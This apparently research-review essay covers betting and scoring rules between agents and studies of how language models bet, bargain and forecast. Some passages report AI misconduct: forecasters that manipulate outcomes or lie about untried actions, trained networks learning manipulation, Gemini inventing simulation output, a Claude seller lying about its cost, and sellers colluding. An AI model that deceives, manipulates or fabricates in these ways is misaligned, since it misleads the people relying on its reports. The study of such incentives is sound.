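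The agents could instead discuss the evidence first and then submit sealed reports. But A gains its 80 cents only if B doesn't know the result of A's test, so A has a reason to say nothing or to mislead B. A Brier bet rewards agents for reporting honestly but not for sharing evidence beforehand.

An observer who wants a single forecast has to combine the sealed reports. Averaging 0.8 and 0.6 gives 0.7, but someone who knew both test results would say 0.857. To get 0.857 from the reports, the observer has to know that the agents started at 0.5 and that their tests were independent. If both agents had consulted the same test and reported 0.8, the right forecast would be 0.8, but an observer who treated their evidence as independent would say 0.94.

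### Models trained on the same data

Two copies of one language model share their training data, so when they disagree, the cause must be something that happened after training. They may have different documents in their contexts, have used different tools, or have reasoned differently because of randomness in how they generate text. The right response to the same pair of reports depends on which of these caused the disagreement.

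If the copies hold separate pieces of evidence, as in the example with two tests, reports of 0.8 and 0.6 may justify a credence of 0.857. If they read the same document and their reports differ only by chance, neither knows anything the other doesn't, and a credence of about 0.70 makes more sense. A copy that hears only the number 0.6 can't tell which credence is right, because it doesn't know what the other copy saw.

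When two copies of a model disagree by chance, each may calculate that it expects to gain $0.40 from a bet, but neither is more likely to be closer to the truth, so on average they gain nothing. A copy can gain an advantage by reasoning through the question several times and reporting the average. If a single answer varies around the model's typical one with a standard deviation of 0.1, this variation costs a copy an average of $0.10 per bet at a scale of $10. Averaging four independent answers reduces the cost to $0.025.

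When one copy has a search tool and the other doesn't, the bet resembles the one between the better test and the worse test. The copy without the tool should decline if it can. If a designer requires it to take part, it will have a reason to be honest but should expect to lose.

All this assumes that models update roughly as the theory requires, though they don't have to be perfectly rational. *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos, 2021) shows which errors in processing information allow agents to agree to disagree and which do not. One of the conditions for preventing such disagreement is that an agent never rules out the truth, which a model that misreads a document may well do.

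Models can also be made to reach agreement without a common prior. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) show how to convert any predictive model into one that can exchange forecasts with a partner and revise them. They require each side's forecasts to be right on average, given its own latest forecast and the partner's previous one. For example, when a model forecasts 0.7 after its partner forecasts 0.6, the event should happen 70 percent of the time.

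If both sides meet this condition over many questions, their forecasts come within ε of each other on all but a fraction δ of the questions after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. For example, they would need at most 1,000 rounds to agree within 0.1 on 90 percent of questions. Their final forecasts are also more accurate than their initial ones. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) develops related protocols for parties that learn only from their own data and exchange only predictions.

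An agent that deliberately distorts its forecasts breaks the condition, since the event would not happen at the rate the agent forecasts. These protocols therefore suit models that have no reason to mislead each other. Two models that stand to gain money or reward from a later bet have such a reason, so a designer who wants both honest wagers and shared evidence should collect the sealed reports before letting the models talk.

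## What if agents dislike risk, have other interests or can influence the outcome?

The proof that an agent does best by reporting its true credence in a Brier bet assumes that the agent cares only about its average winnings from the bet. But an agent may dislike risk, stand to gain or lose from the event in some other way, or be able to affect whether the event happens. Any of these can give it a reason to misreport, even if its credence is fixed and it learns nothing from the other agent's report.

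### Agents that dislike risk

Economists describe an agent's attitude to risk with a utility function, which gives how much the agent values ending up with a given amount of money. If the agent is risk-averse, each extra dollar is worth less to it than the last. Let u₁ be the value to A of one more dollar if the event happens, and u₀ the value if it does not.

Suppose A raises its report r by a tiny amount d in a Brier bet with scale K. A ends up with 2K(1 − r)d more if the event happens and 2Krd less if it does not. At A's best report, these two effects balance:

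p · u₁ · (1 − r) = (1 − p) · u₀ · r.

Rearranging gives

r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × u₁/u₀.

If A is indifferent to risk, u₁ equals u₀ and A reports its credence. But if A is risk-averse and buys contracts from B, it is richer if the event happens, so a dollar is worth less to it then. This makes u₁/u₀ less than 1, and A reports less than its credence. A's best report is still above B's, because if the two reports were equal there would be no bet and so no risk to reduce.

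Suppose A's utility is the logarithm of its wealth, so that a dollar is worth half as much to it when it has twice as much money. A has credence 0.8, B reports 0.6 and the scale is $10. A's best report is 0.746 if its wealth is $10 and 0.794 if its wealth is $100. Keeping the scale small relative to the agents' wealth therefore removes most of the distortion, but also weakens the incentive to report accurately.

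Honesty is no longer a dominant strategy, and A has to guess what B will report. If A had $10 and B reported 0.9, A would report about 0.82. If both agents had $10 and logarithmic utility, and each could predict the other's report, they would report 0.76 and 0.65. An observer would see a disagreement of 0.11, although their credences differ by 0.20.

### Paying in lottery tickets

An agent's attitude to risk doesn't matter if the bet changes only its chance of winning a fixed prize. If it wins with probability P, its expected utility is P times the utility of winning plus (1 − P) times the utility of not winning. This rises linearly with P, so any agent that wants the prize should maximize P. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) applies this idea to a single forecaster, who wins the prize if the forecast's error is smaller than a random number. With squared error, the chance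 of winning is 1 minus the Brier score.

Two agents could compete for one prize in the same way. Suppose a sponsor offers $8, gives each agent half of the tickets and has the agents make a Brier bet with them. If A's credence is 0.8 and B's is 0.6, and both report honestly, each expects a 52 percent chance of winning. If A reported 0.7 instead, its chance would fall to 51.5 percent by its own estimate, however much it disliked risk.

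Without a sponsor, the agents have to put up the prize themselves, as in the lottery that Chen and colleagues proposed. In the earlier example, A stakes $20 for a 51 percent chance of winning $40. If A has $100 and logarithmic utility, it would rather keep its $20. A risk-averse agent therefore has a reason not to join the lottery, even though it would have a reason to be honest once it had joined.

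Experiments with people raise another doubt. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told students the chance that a computer had selected a red urn, then asked them to report it for a chance to win $8 under the lottery rule. The researchers told every student that an accurate report would give the best chance of winning, but showed only some of them how each possible report would affect that chance.

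Students who saw the numbers gave a false report 41.5 percent of the time, compared with 21.7 percent for those who did not. When the true chance was not one half, the rates were 52.8 and 20.3 percent. The students who saw the numbers tended to move their reports toward one half. In another group, which learned about the incentives gradually from feedback, false reports rose from 22 percent in the first two rounds to 34 percent in the last two.

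Risk aversion doesn't explain this, since the students' attitudes to risk did not predict their errors. Danz and colleagues suggest that some students were hedging. If the urn has a 0.8 chance of being red, an honest report wins 96 percent of the time when it is red and 36 percent when it is blue. A report of 0.7 wins 91 and 51 percent of the time. A student who looks at the two cases separately sees a gain of 15 points for a loss of 5, although the overall chance of winning falls from 84 to 83 percent. A calculator that combined the two figures reduced false reports, but they remained more common than among students who saw no numbers.

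*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa, 2025) confirmed the bias by reanalyzing the original data. But a new experiment in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat* (Healy and Kagel) found much less misreporting. When the right answer was 60 percent, 96.6 percent of people under the lottery rule gave it, even though they could see the incentives. Even under a rule that rewarded people for claiming certainty, about 90 percent of individuals answered that question honestly. Healy and Kagel also had pairs agree on answers by chat, and the transcripts contained little evidence of deliberate manipulation.

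One possible reason for the difference is that the students in the original experiment clicked on a slider, while Healy and Kagel's subjects typed a number. The two studies found different rates of misreporting, but neither found that showing people the detailed incentives made them more honest. Healy and Kagel recommend explaining the payment rule in the instructions and leaving it off the screen where people answer.

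### Agents with something else at stake

Suppose A owns a claim that pays $20 if the event happens. If A is indifferent to risk, this doesn't affect its report, because it collects the $20 whatever it says. But if A has $10 in cash and logarithmic utility, the claim makes a dollar worth much less to it when the event happens. With a credence of 0.8, A's best report against B's 0.6 is now 0.58. A therefore sells contracts to B to insure itself against the event not happening, even though it thinks the event is more likely than B does. An observer comparing their reports would wrongly conclude that B thinks the event is more likely.

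An observer who knew A's wealth, holdings and utility function could correct for this. Often nobody knows them, and then the observer can't infer A's credence from the bet, because the bet depends only on the product of the credence odds and the ratio u₁/u₀. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralyzed. She thinks he has a 10 percent chance of recovering within a year, and she would value money more if he recovered and they could spend it together. If a dollar would be worth twice as much to her then, her best report in a small bet is 0.18, the same as for someone who has a credence of 0.18 and values money equally whether or not he recovers.

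The statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory infers people's beliefs from their choices between bets, admitted in a letter to Robert Aumann that the problem was serious, but he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Lottery tickets don't solve the problem, because the woman would also value the prize more if her husband recovered.

Tsakas's solution is to have the woman bet on something other than her husband's health. Suppose he is in a trial that gives him an even chance of getting a drug or a placebo. She makes two bets on whether he got the placebo, one that counts only if he recovers and one that counts only if he does not. Once his health is settled, she has no reason to care which he took, so each bet can reveal her credence that he got the placebo, given that outcome.

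For example, suppose she thinks the drug would raise his chance of recovery to 30 percent. Her credence that he took the placebo is then 0.25 if he recovers and 0.5625 if he does not. The weighted average of these must equal 0.5, the known chance that he took the placebo, so she must give recovery a 20 percent chance overall. Her credence that he will recover on the placebo is therefore 0.25 × 0.20/0.5, or 10 percent, which was her original credence. Two agents could make Brier bets on the placebo in the same way. The method requires a suitable second question and an agent that updates its beliefs correctly.

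### Reports that affect a decision

Even an agent that is indifferent to risk will misreport if it cares how others act on its report. Suppose a city spends more on flood barriers when A reports a higher chance of a flood, and A earns 2 cents from construction for every percentage point it adds to its report. In a Brier bet with a scale of $10, a misreport of size m costs A $10 × m² and earns it $2 × m. A does best to add 0.1, reporting 0.9 instead of 0.8. At a scale of $100, it would add only 0.01.

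Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, prove that no payment rule with a finite budget can remove this distortion entirely, unless the decision ignores the agents' beliefs. If the city bases its spending on the average belief of n experts, the worst-case distortion of its spending is at least roughly

(γ/β) × (ℓ²/n),

where γ limits the experts' total outside interest, β is the budget for paying them, and ℓ is the amount by which spending rises as the average belief goes from 0 to 1. Wüthrich and colleagues also design a rule that nearly achieves this bound, by concentrating the rewards for accuracy where the decision is most sensitive to the reports.

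Bribes are easier to counter than interests the experts already have. If a construction company has to pay experts to exaggerate, a city with a large enough budget can reward accurate forecasts so well that the bribes would cost the company more than they are worth. The company then offers none, and the city can make the decision it would make if it knew the experts' beliefs.

### Agents that can change the outcome

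The theory of scoring rules usually assumes that forecasters can't affect what they forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956. A bet gives both sides a reason to influence the outcome. If A and B honestly report 0.8 and 0.6 at a scale of $10, A holds four contracts and is $4 better off if the event happens than if it doesn't. A would pay up to 40 cents to raise the chance by ten percentage points, and B would pay as much to lower it by the same amount.

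An agent that plans to interfere will also change its report. If A can make the event certain, A should report 1 and win $1.60 from B, instead of the $0.40 it expected from an honest bet. If B can prevent the event, B should report 0 and win $6.40 from A. B could spend almost $6 on sabotage and still gain more than it expected from an honest bet. The more confident A is that the event will happen, the more B can gain by preventing it.

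Wüthrich and colleagues describe similar work on forecasters who are paid by a sponsor and can influence the outcome. For example, an employee might predict that software will be late and then delay it. Shi and colleagues showed in 2009 that with n forecasters, a sponsor may have to pay up to n times as much to remove the incentive for harmful interference.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

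A forecaster can also influence an event just by publishing a forecast. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts the probability of a bank run. Readers who see a high probability withdraw their money and make the run more likely. In this example, any one of the forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would prove correct if published. They call such a forecast a fixed point and treat it as the standard of honesty.

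Under the Brier score, honest forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 each have an expected penalty of 0.09, compared with 0.24 for 0.6. The AI therefore has a reason to avoid 0.6, but no reason to prefer a safe bank to a failing one.

The best forecast is often not a fixed point, meaning a report that equals the chance it produces. If a forecaster reports r and the chance of the event becomes f, the expected Brier penalty is (f − r)² + f(1 − f), but the report now also affects the second term, which shrinks as f approaches 0 or 1. Suppose the chance is 0.80 if A reports 0.80, and rises by 0.02 for every 0.10 that A adds to its report. If A reports 0.90, the chance becomes 0.82, and A's expected penalty falls from 0.160 to 0.154. If the chance instead rose by 0.05 for every 0.10, A would do best to report 1.00, although the chance would be only 0.90.

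Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem in some situations, and that under mild assumptions the best forecast is almost never a fixed point. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that proper scores can reward manipulation.

When there are only two outcomes and the forecaster's influence is limited, a designer can choose a score that makes the error as small as they like. But the score has to reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, and Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a model trained on it might forecast poorly where the rewards are small. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error as small as the designer likes. In 948 simulations with five outcomes and the Brier score, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged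 0.10.

### Two forecasters in competition

In a Brier bet, the term f(1 − f) appears in both agents' scores and cancels out, so A is not rewarded for making the event predictable. A's expected gain is the usual scale × [(f − b)² − (f − r)²], where b is B's report. If B sees A's report first and correctly forecasts the resulting chance, the first term is zero and A does best to report its fixed point of 0.80. But if B stays at 0.6, A can gain by pushing the chance further from 0.6, which makes B's forecast less accurate. With the weaker influence in the example above, A would report 0.867.

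Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, uses this cancellation to help a decision-maker choose between actions. A forecast often influences an event only through what people do in response, so the decision-maker asks for a separate forecast for each action it might take. But a single forecaster can then gain by lying. Suppose the first action succeeds with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.25. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker takes the first action, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the first action has only a 0.2 chance of success, the decision-maker takes the second, and the expected penalty falls to 0.1875. Nobody discovers the lie because the decision-maker never tries the first action.

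Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no score treating all outcomes alike can prevent this if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. Hudson solves the problem by adding a second forecaster and having the two bet on the difference between their scores for the action taken, as in a Brier bet. The decision-maker judges each action by its more favorable forecast.

If both forecasters claimed 0.2 for the first action, either could report the true figure of 0.5 instead. The decision-maker would then take that action, and the honest forecaster would expect to gain 0.09 from its rival. If only one forecaster lied, the decision-maker would take the first action anyway and the liar would expect to lose 0.09. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes its preferred action and both forecasters report honestly on that action. Among scores that treat actions,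 outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum scores can achieve this.

The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities and that they influence the outcome only through the choice of action, so the actions need to be specific. If the options are two restaurants, for example, a forecast of how much someone will enjoy lunch may still affect what they order. Forecasts for actions not taken don't have to be honest, but a decision-maker can give the forecasters a reason to be honest about every acceptable action by sometimes choosing among those actions at random.

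Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded the networks for influencing a simulated decision-maker. Networks trained alone became accurate about the actions they steered the decision-maker toward, but their accuracy across all actions improved at first and then fell sharply. Networks trained in zero-sum competition became more accurate on both measures and led to better decisions. Competition also removed manipulation from networks that had already learned it. It worked fastest when the two competing forecasts came from the same network with different parts randomly switched off.

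### When one forecaster knows more

The result can fail if one forecaster knows more than the other. Suppose A knows that the first action succeeds with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.1. B knows little and honestly reports 0.5 for the first and 0.6 for the second.

If A is honest, the decision-maker takes the first action and A expects to gain $0.40 at a scale of $10. If A reports 0.5 for the first action and the truth for the second, the decision-maker relies on B's 0.6 and takes the second. A then expects to gain $2.50, because B is badly wrong about that action. The decision-maker gets a 10 percent chance of success instead of 70 percent. Averaging the two forecasts wouldn't help, since A could report 0 for the first action and get the same result.

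Hudson tried to extend the proof to forecasters with different information, but says in *Avoiding incentives for performative prediction in AI*, a progress report on the funding site Manifund, that the attempt failed and that a solution probably doesn't exist without unrealistic assumptions. Private information made no difference in the simulations. But one version of the experiment relied on switching off random parts of one network, which gives neither forecaster a lasting advantage, so it is weak evidence about a model with a search tool competing against one without.

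### Models trained on expected reward

Risk aversion is the easiest of these problems to avoid in training. Reinforcement learning usually adjusts a model to increase its average reward, so using the winnings from a Brier bet directly as reward favors honest reports without any lottery. This changes if the designer transforms the winnings first. Suppose the scale is $10, B reports 0.6 and the training process counts any loss above $1 as $1. With a credence of 0.8, A would then do best to claim certainty, because that would increase its possible winnings without increasing its counted loss. Rewarding an agent for beating its rival, whatever the margin, can also distort reports.

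Other rewards don't distort the model's reports if the reports can't affect them. If a report also earns a bonus for pleasing a user, the model faces the same trade-off as the expert with an interest in flood barriers. A larger betting scale reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it.

Influence over the outcome remains a problem, because an agent can raise its average reward by making profitable events happen. For example, a debater could do this if it can sway the judge who settles its bet. Oesterheld and colleagues show that designers can remove the incentive by treating the outcome's probabilities as fixed each time they adjust the model, so that training never rewards a forecast for changing them. Training on questions that were settled before the model made its forecast has a similar effect.

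Hudson warns that this may not be enough. A model trained only on historical questions might learn to choose whichever forecast it expects to score best. On those questions, that would always be the honest forecast, so training would not distinguish this model from one that had learned to report honestly. The model could then manipulate outcomes once people started acting on its forecasts.

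## How do language models behave when they bet and bargain?

The calculations so far assume that each agent has one credence in an event and reports whatever earns it the most. Language models do not reliably meet either assumption. Researchers have tested them mostly with play money and invented goods, and most of the results concern bargaining over prices rather than bets on events.

### Probabilities that do not add up

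Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for the probabilities of future events, using questions whose answers must be consistent with each other. In one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50 percent chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election. In another, it gave a 55 percent chance that a non-Democrat would win, so the two probabilities added up to 105 percent.

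A rival bettor can profit from these answers whoever wins. It sells the model one contract on each outcome, at 0.50 and 0.55, collects 1.05 and pays out 1, for a profit of 0.05. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The rival can repeat the trade for as long as the model keeps buying.

Some of the gaps were wider. Gemini gave 35 percent to a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan before September 2026 and 88 percent to no such blockade, so a rival could gain 0.23 per pair by selling it both contracts. It also gave Russia a 60 percent chance of controlling at least 70 percent of Donbas at the end of October 2026, but an 80 percent chance of controlling at least 75 percent. A rival could sell the model the second contract for 0.80, buy the first from it for 0.60 and keep the 0.20 difference. The rival would gain another 1 if Russia controlled between 70 and 75 percent.

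A Brier bet limits this damage. The model's 55 percent for a non-Democrat implies 45 percent for a Democrat, so the rival can profit in the same way as the agent in the middle did from two others that disagreed. Suppose the rival makes a Brier bet with the model on each outcome, at a scale of $10, and reports 0.475 for a Democrat and 0.525 for anyone else. The rival gains 1.25 cents whoever wins. If the model's two probabilities add up to 1 + d, the sure profit is the scale times d²/2, so the model would lose 26 cents on its Taiwan answers.

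Filbry and colleagues tested whether language models' probabilities follow three rules, using ten scenarios for each rule. The probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1, a harder target should never be rated more likely than an easier one, and rewording a question should not change the answer. When every question had its own chat, almost every combination of model and rule produced violations in more than half of the scenarios. When linked questions shared a chat, the share of scenarios with violations fell to 10 percent for Gemini, and Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model, broke a rule in only one scenario out of 30.

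The figures for separate chats probably make the models look worse than they are. The researchers counted any discrepancy, however small, and the models' answers vary randomly between chats, so a model whose answers scattered by a few points around a consistent average would often fail. Gemini 2.5 Pro also ran at a low reasoning setting and is well behind today's best models.

Each chat counts as a separate agent with its own credence, but "Gemini" does not have one. This distinction does little to help an owner whose chats all bet from the same account. Such an owner would do better to put linked questions in one chat.

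The theory also requires agents to update correctly on evidence, and reasoning greatly affects how well models do this. Filbry and colleagues gave models experimental results about invented proteins, for which the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities. In one example, Gemma's answer was 0.643 with reasoning switched off and 0.967, the correct probability, with it on. In a Brier bet at a scale of $10 against an opponent who reported the correct probability, the answer without reasoning would lose $1.05 on average.

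On a harder problem that required a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not run one and made up the output. It gave a probability of 0.847 to a protein whose probability was 0.261. Once it could run code, its estimate was 0.266.

### Stakes in play money

In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max predict whether six other models would correctly answer each of 100 mathematics and logic questions. In the betting runs, each predictor started with a million imaginary coins and staked between 1 and 100,000 on every prediction, at even odds. In the control runs, it only said yes or no. Each condition produced 5,400 predictions.

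The predictors were right 81.5 percent of the time with money and 79.1 percent without. If money made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 9 percent of the time. The betting runs improved faster, from 75.3 percent in the first of four rounds to 87.2 percent in the last, while the control runs went from 79.4 to 82.3 percent. But nearly half of the betting runs' extra improvement comes from their lower starting accuracy.

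Stake size was more informative.

| Coins staked | Bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

The predictors' balances grew to an average of 6.7 million coins, so they could afford much larger bets in the later rounds, when they were also more accurate. This may explain some of the rise from 76 to 89, but it can't explain the 98.8 percent, because average accuracy didn't exceed 87.2 percent in any round.

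The task was also fairly easy to learn. Four of the six answering models got at least 90 percent of the questions right, and the other two got 22 and 38 percent. A predictor that always expected the four to succeed and the two to fail would have been right 86 percent of the time. The predictors may therefore have bet large stakes mainly because they had worked out which models were strong.

Todasco's payment rule gives agents no reason to scale their stakes to their confidence. At even odds, an agent that cares only about its expected balance should bet the maximum on its surest predictions until the money runs out. In the first round, that means about 100,000 coins on each of ten predictions and one coin on each of the other 140. The models spread their money more cautiously, which is why their stakes carried information about their confidence. But caution could also hide that information,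 as when Qwen staked one coin on every prediction in the opening round of one run.

The control runs can't show whether money helped the models express confidence, because Todasco did not ask the models how confident they were in those runs. A yes or no and a stake are also not enough to calculate calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. Adding a third condition, with a request for a probability and no mention of money, would settle whether the bet adds anything.

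### Betting on the World Cup

Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, asked four models for both probabilities and bets. Before each of the 104 matches, the models searched the web, estimated the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and staked up to $100 of imaginary money at real odds. The Brier scores below add up the squared differences between forecast and outcome for all three results, so they range from 0 to 2.

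| | Brier score | Total staked | Return | Bets against the market's favorite | Correlation of stake with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | $1,519 | −18.1% | 58% | −0.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4729 | $1,471 | +8.0% | 36% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | $8,660 | +3.7% | 14% | 0.54 |
| Grok (expert mode) | 0.4706 | $6,305 | +10.3% | 5% | 0.85 |
| Betting market | 0.4688 | | | | |

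Claude had the best Brier score of the four models and the worst return, so profit was a poor guide to which model had the best probabilities. Favorites did unusually well in this tournament. Those with a market probability of about 62 percent won 78 percent of the time, and betting $100 on the favorite in every match would have made $1,041.

The favorites' luck also affects the calibration results. All four models were underconfident, in that their top picks won more often than they had predicted. The average gap ranged from 6.8 percentage points for Gemini to 11.6 for Claude. In a tournament with more upsets, the same forecasts might have looked well calibrated.

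Grok mostly bet more on teams that were more likely to win, whether or not the odds were good. Ding and colleagues describe its staking as similar to the Kelly strategy, but that strategy sizes a bet by the bettor's advantage over the price, and Grok's stakes had a correlation of only 0.13 with the advantage it claimed. Claude looked for outcomes it thought the market had underpriced, as a bettor who trusts its own probabilities should. It lost 24 percent on its bets against the favorite. Claude made no money by disagreeing with the market here, although 73 bets are too few to say much about its skill.

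### Shading in auctions and negotiations

Shading is easiest to measure when researchers tell an agent what a good is worth to it. The simplest test is a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. An agent's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays, so bidding the good's true value to it is a dominant strategy.

Many models plan to shade their bids anyway. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) classifies 150 bidding plans from each of several models and finds that a Gemini model planned to shade in 88 percent of its plans, but Gemma in only 4 percent. The amount of shading also varied, with GPT-4o bidding $33.90 for something worth $34 to it and Gemini bidding $8.50 for something worth $17. Some models, like the people in Parco and Murphy's experiment, shade when it can't help them, so they might also shade in a Brier bet.

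*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in double auctions where trades settled at the midpoint price. Three buyers and three sellers, all copies of one model, each submitted a single bid or ask. When the agents knew only how the traders ranked by value and cost, Claude Opus 5.5 captured 94.6 percent of the possible gains and Grok 4.7 captured 97.4 percent. When they knew everyone's exact values and costs, the figures fell to 64.1 and 62.1 percent.

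Nine of the ten models did worse with exact information. When acting as sellers, all the models asked for more above their costs, and when acting as buyers, all but one bid further below their values. The bids and asks still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, but the bids were often too low to meet the asks.

Agents that know each other's values have many equilibrium prices to choose from, so they have to settle on the same one. Copies of one model apparently each aimed for a price that favored their own side, even though they reason alike and so might seem well placed to agree. Erdogan and colleagues used a low reasoning setting, and more reasoning might have helped.

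Erdogan and colleagues did not calculate equilibrium bids, and the agents could not have, because nobody told them how the values were distributed. With rankings alone, Claude Sonnet 5 captured 93.6 percent of the gains and GPT-5.1 captured 98.9 percent. Both figures lie between the theoretical 84 percent for one buyer and one seller and the theoretical 99 percent or more for six of each. The comparison is loose because Erdogan and colleagues selected their markets to include different sizes of gain.

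Their bargaining experiment, in which one agent names a price and the other accepts or refuses, is a closer comparison. If the first agent knows the other's limit, it should take almost all the gains. GPT-5.1 did so as a seller, keeping 97.3 percent of the gains when it made the offer and 0.4 percent when it received one. When the agents knew only that some price would suit both, its shares were 68.8 and 27.4 percent.

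Other models made plain mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a losing price in 13 of the 180 negotiations in which it lacked exact information. In 11 of those cases, it recommended refusing in its written explanation.

### Two agents with private limits

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) is the study closest to a wager between two agents. A buyer and a seller played Chatterjee and Samuelson's double auction, modified to allow messages and up to six rounds. Each of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, played against itself in 80 trials per condition.

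Buyers and sellers reached a deal at least 97.5 percent of the time. This does not contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, because every buyer valued the item more than every seller did. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's lowest acceptable price was never above $2.10 and the buyer's highest was never below it, so they could always have agreed on $2.10.

The less informed agent got the better price, the opposite of what standard bargaining theory predicts. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 sellers knew the buyer's limit but the buyers did not know the seller's, the buyers took 70 percent of the gains from trade. The uninformed agents opened with offers beyond the other side's true limit in about two-thirds of trials, and the informed agents made concessions. An observer who assumed equilibrium play would therefore correct these offers in the wrong direction.

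How much a model gives up can also depend on its instructions. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had a buyer with private information about demand negotiate a supply contract with an uninformed seller. The agents agreed in 98.9 percent of cases but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in theory. The delay destroyed 21 to 34 percent of the possible gains. The level of patience requested in the prompt accounted for 90 percent of the explained variation in how the agents split the gains. An observer would have to know an agent's prompt to infer its private information from its offers.

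Models can also mislead each other in conversation. In one negotiation from Erdogan and colleagues, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 told a GPT-5.1 buyer that 25 was below its cost. The buyer concluded that the cost was probably above 25 and raised its offer to 26. The seller refused that too, so both got nothing. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) reports significantly more collusion between sellers when they can talk. Both findings are further reasons to collect sealed reports before agents talk.

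There is less evidence about strong models facing weak ones. Erdogan and colleagues tried all six pairings of four models, and every pairing captured less of the gains in auctions when the agents had exact information. But they averaged the results over who bought and who sold, so we can't tell which model did better. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model to sell and paired it with its untrained version as the buyer. The average price was slightly above what the item was worth to the buyer.

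If models played the equilibrium, an observer could undo their shading. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, describes mixed evidence on whether off-the-shelf models reach equilibrium. Kang proves that agents that learn their opponents' strategies from experience eventually come close to an equilibrium in many endlessly repeated games, but two agents that bet only once have no such experience.

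### An experiment on bets about probabilities

None of these bargaining studies measures shading in a bet on an event. An experiment could measure it by giving each agent its own urn and telling it the proportion of red balls, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each agent's contracts would pay according to a draw from its own urn, with the experimenters covering any difference. Neither agent could then learn anything about its own chances from the other's report.

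The agents would each report once, without talking. Under the split-the-difference rule, where the agent with the higher report buys, an agent should in theory report 2p/3 + 1/6, or 0.70 if its urn is 80 percent red. Under a Brier bet, the same agent should report 0.80. A third group would report without a bet, to show how often models misstate a probability for other reasons. If reports scattered around the predicted line with a standard deviation of 0.1, a hundred of them would be enough to estimate the slope to within about 0.07, and so to easily distinguish 2/3 from the slope of 1 expected from truthful reports.

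Pairing strong models with weak ones would test the theory further. Under the split-the-difference rule, a strong model should usually still report 0.70, however much a weak opponent shades. The experimenters could then try real forecasting questions, first measuring each agent's credence with many different prompts, as Smolin and Wilder did.

### Whether models disagree enough to bet

In the World Cup study, all four models agreed on the most likely result in 92 percent of matches. If Claude and Grok had bet $10 per point of difference between their Brier scores, Claude would have been about 10 cents ahead after 104 matches. On the same terms, it would have won about $13 from Gemini, the least accurate of the four.

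Copies of one model can be even more alike. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B trade on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70. With N agents and a correlation of ρ, the group is worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters, which comes to 1.4 for these ten copies. Their market was right 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for one copy working alone, and using 40 copies did not help. The correlation was almost as high when copies of a model answered separately, so they were not just following each other's trades.

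Under the formula, a wager between two copies of a model has the equivalent of 1.18 independent forecasters. A wager between two different models, whose errors had a correlation of 0.40, has the equivalent of 1.43. At these correlations, if each agent is right 70 percent of the time, copies give different answers to about 13 percent of questions and different models to about 25 percent.

When these agents did disagree, their bets would have been large, because their stated confidence was usually 90 to 100 percent. If each gave its own answer a probability of 0.95, each would expect to gain $8.10 from a Brier bet with a scale of $10. The World Cup models, by contrast, would have made tiny bets on almost every match.

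Begin and colleagues attribute much of the similarity to preference optimization, training that steers a model toward answers people prefer. In one family of models, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. Giving the copies different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. The questions were about common misconceptions, which models may well absorb from the same texts, so errors on other subjects could be less alike.

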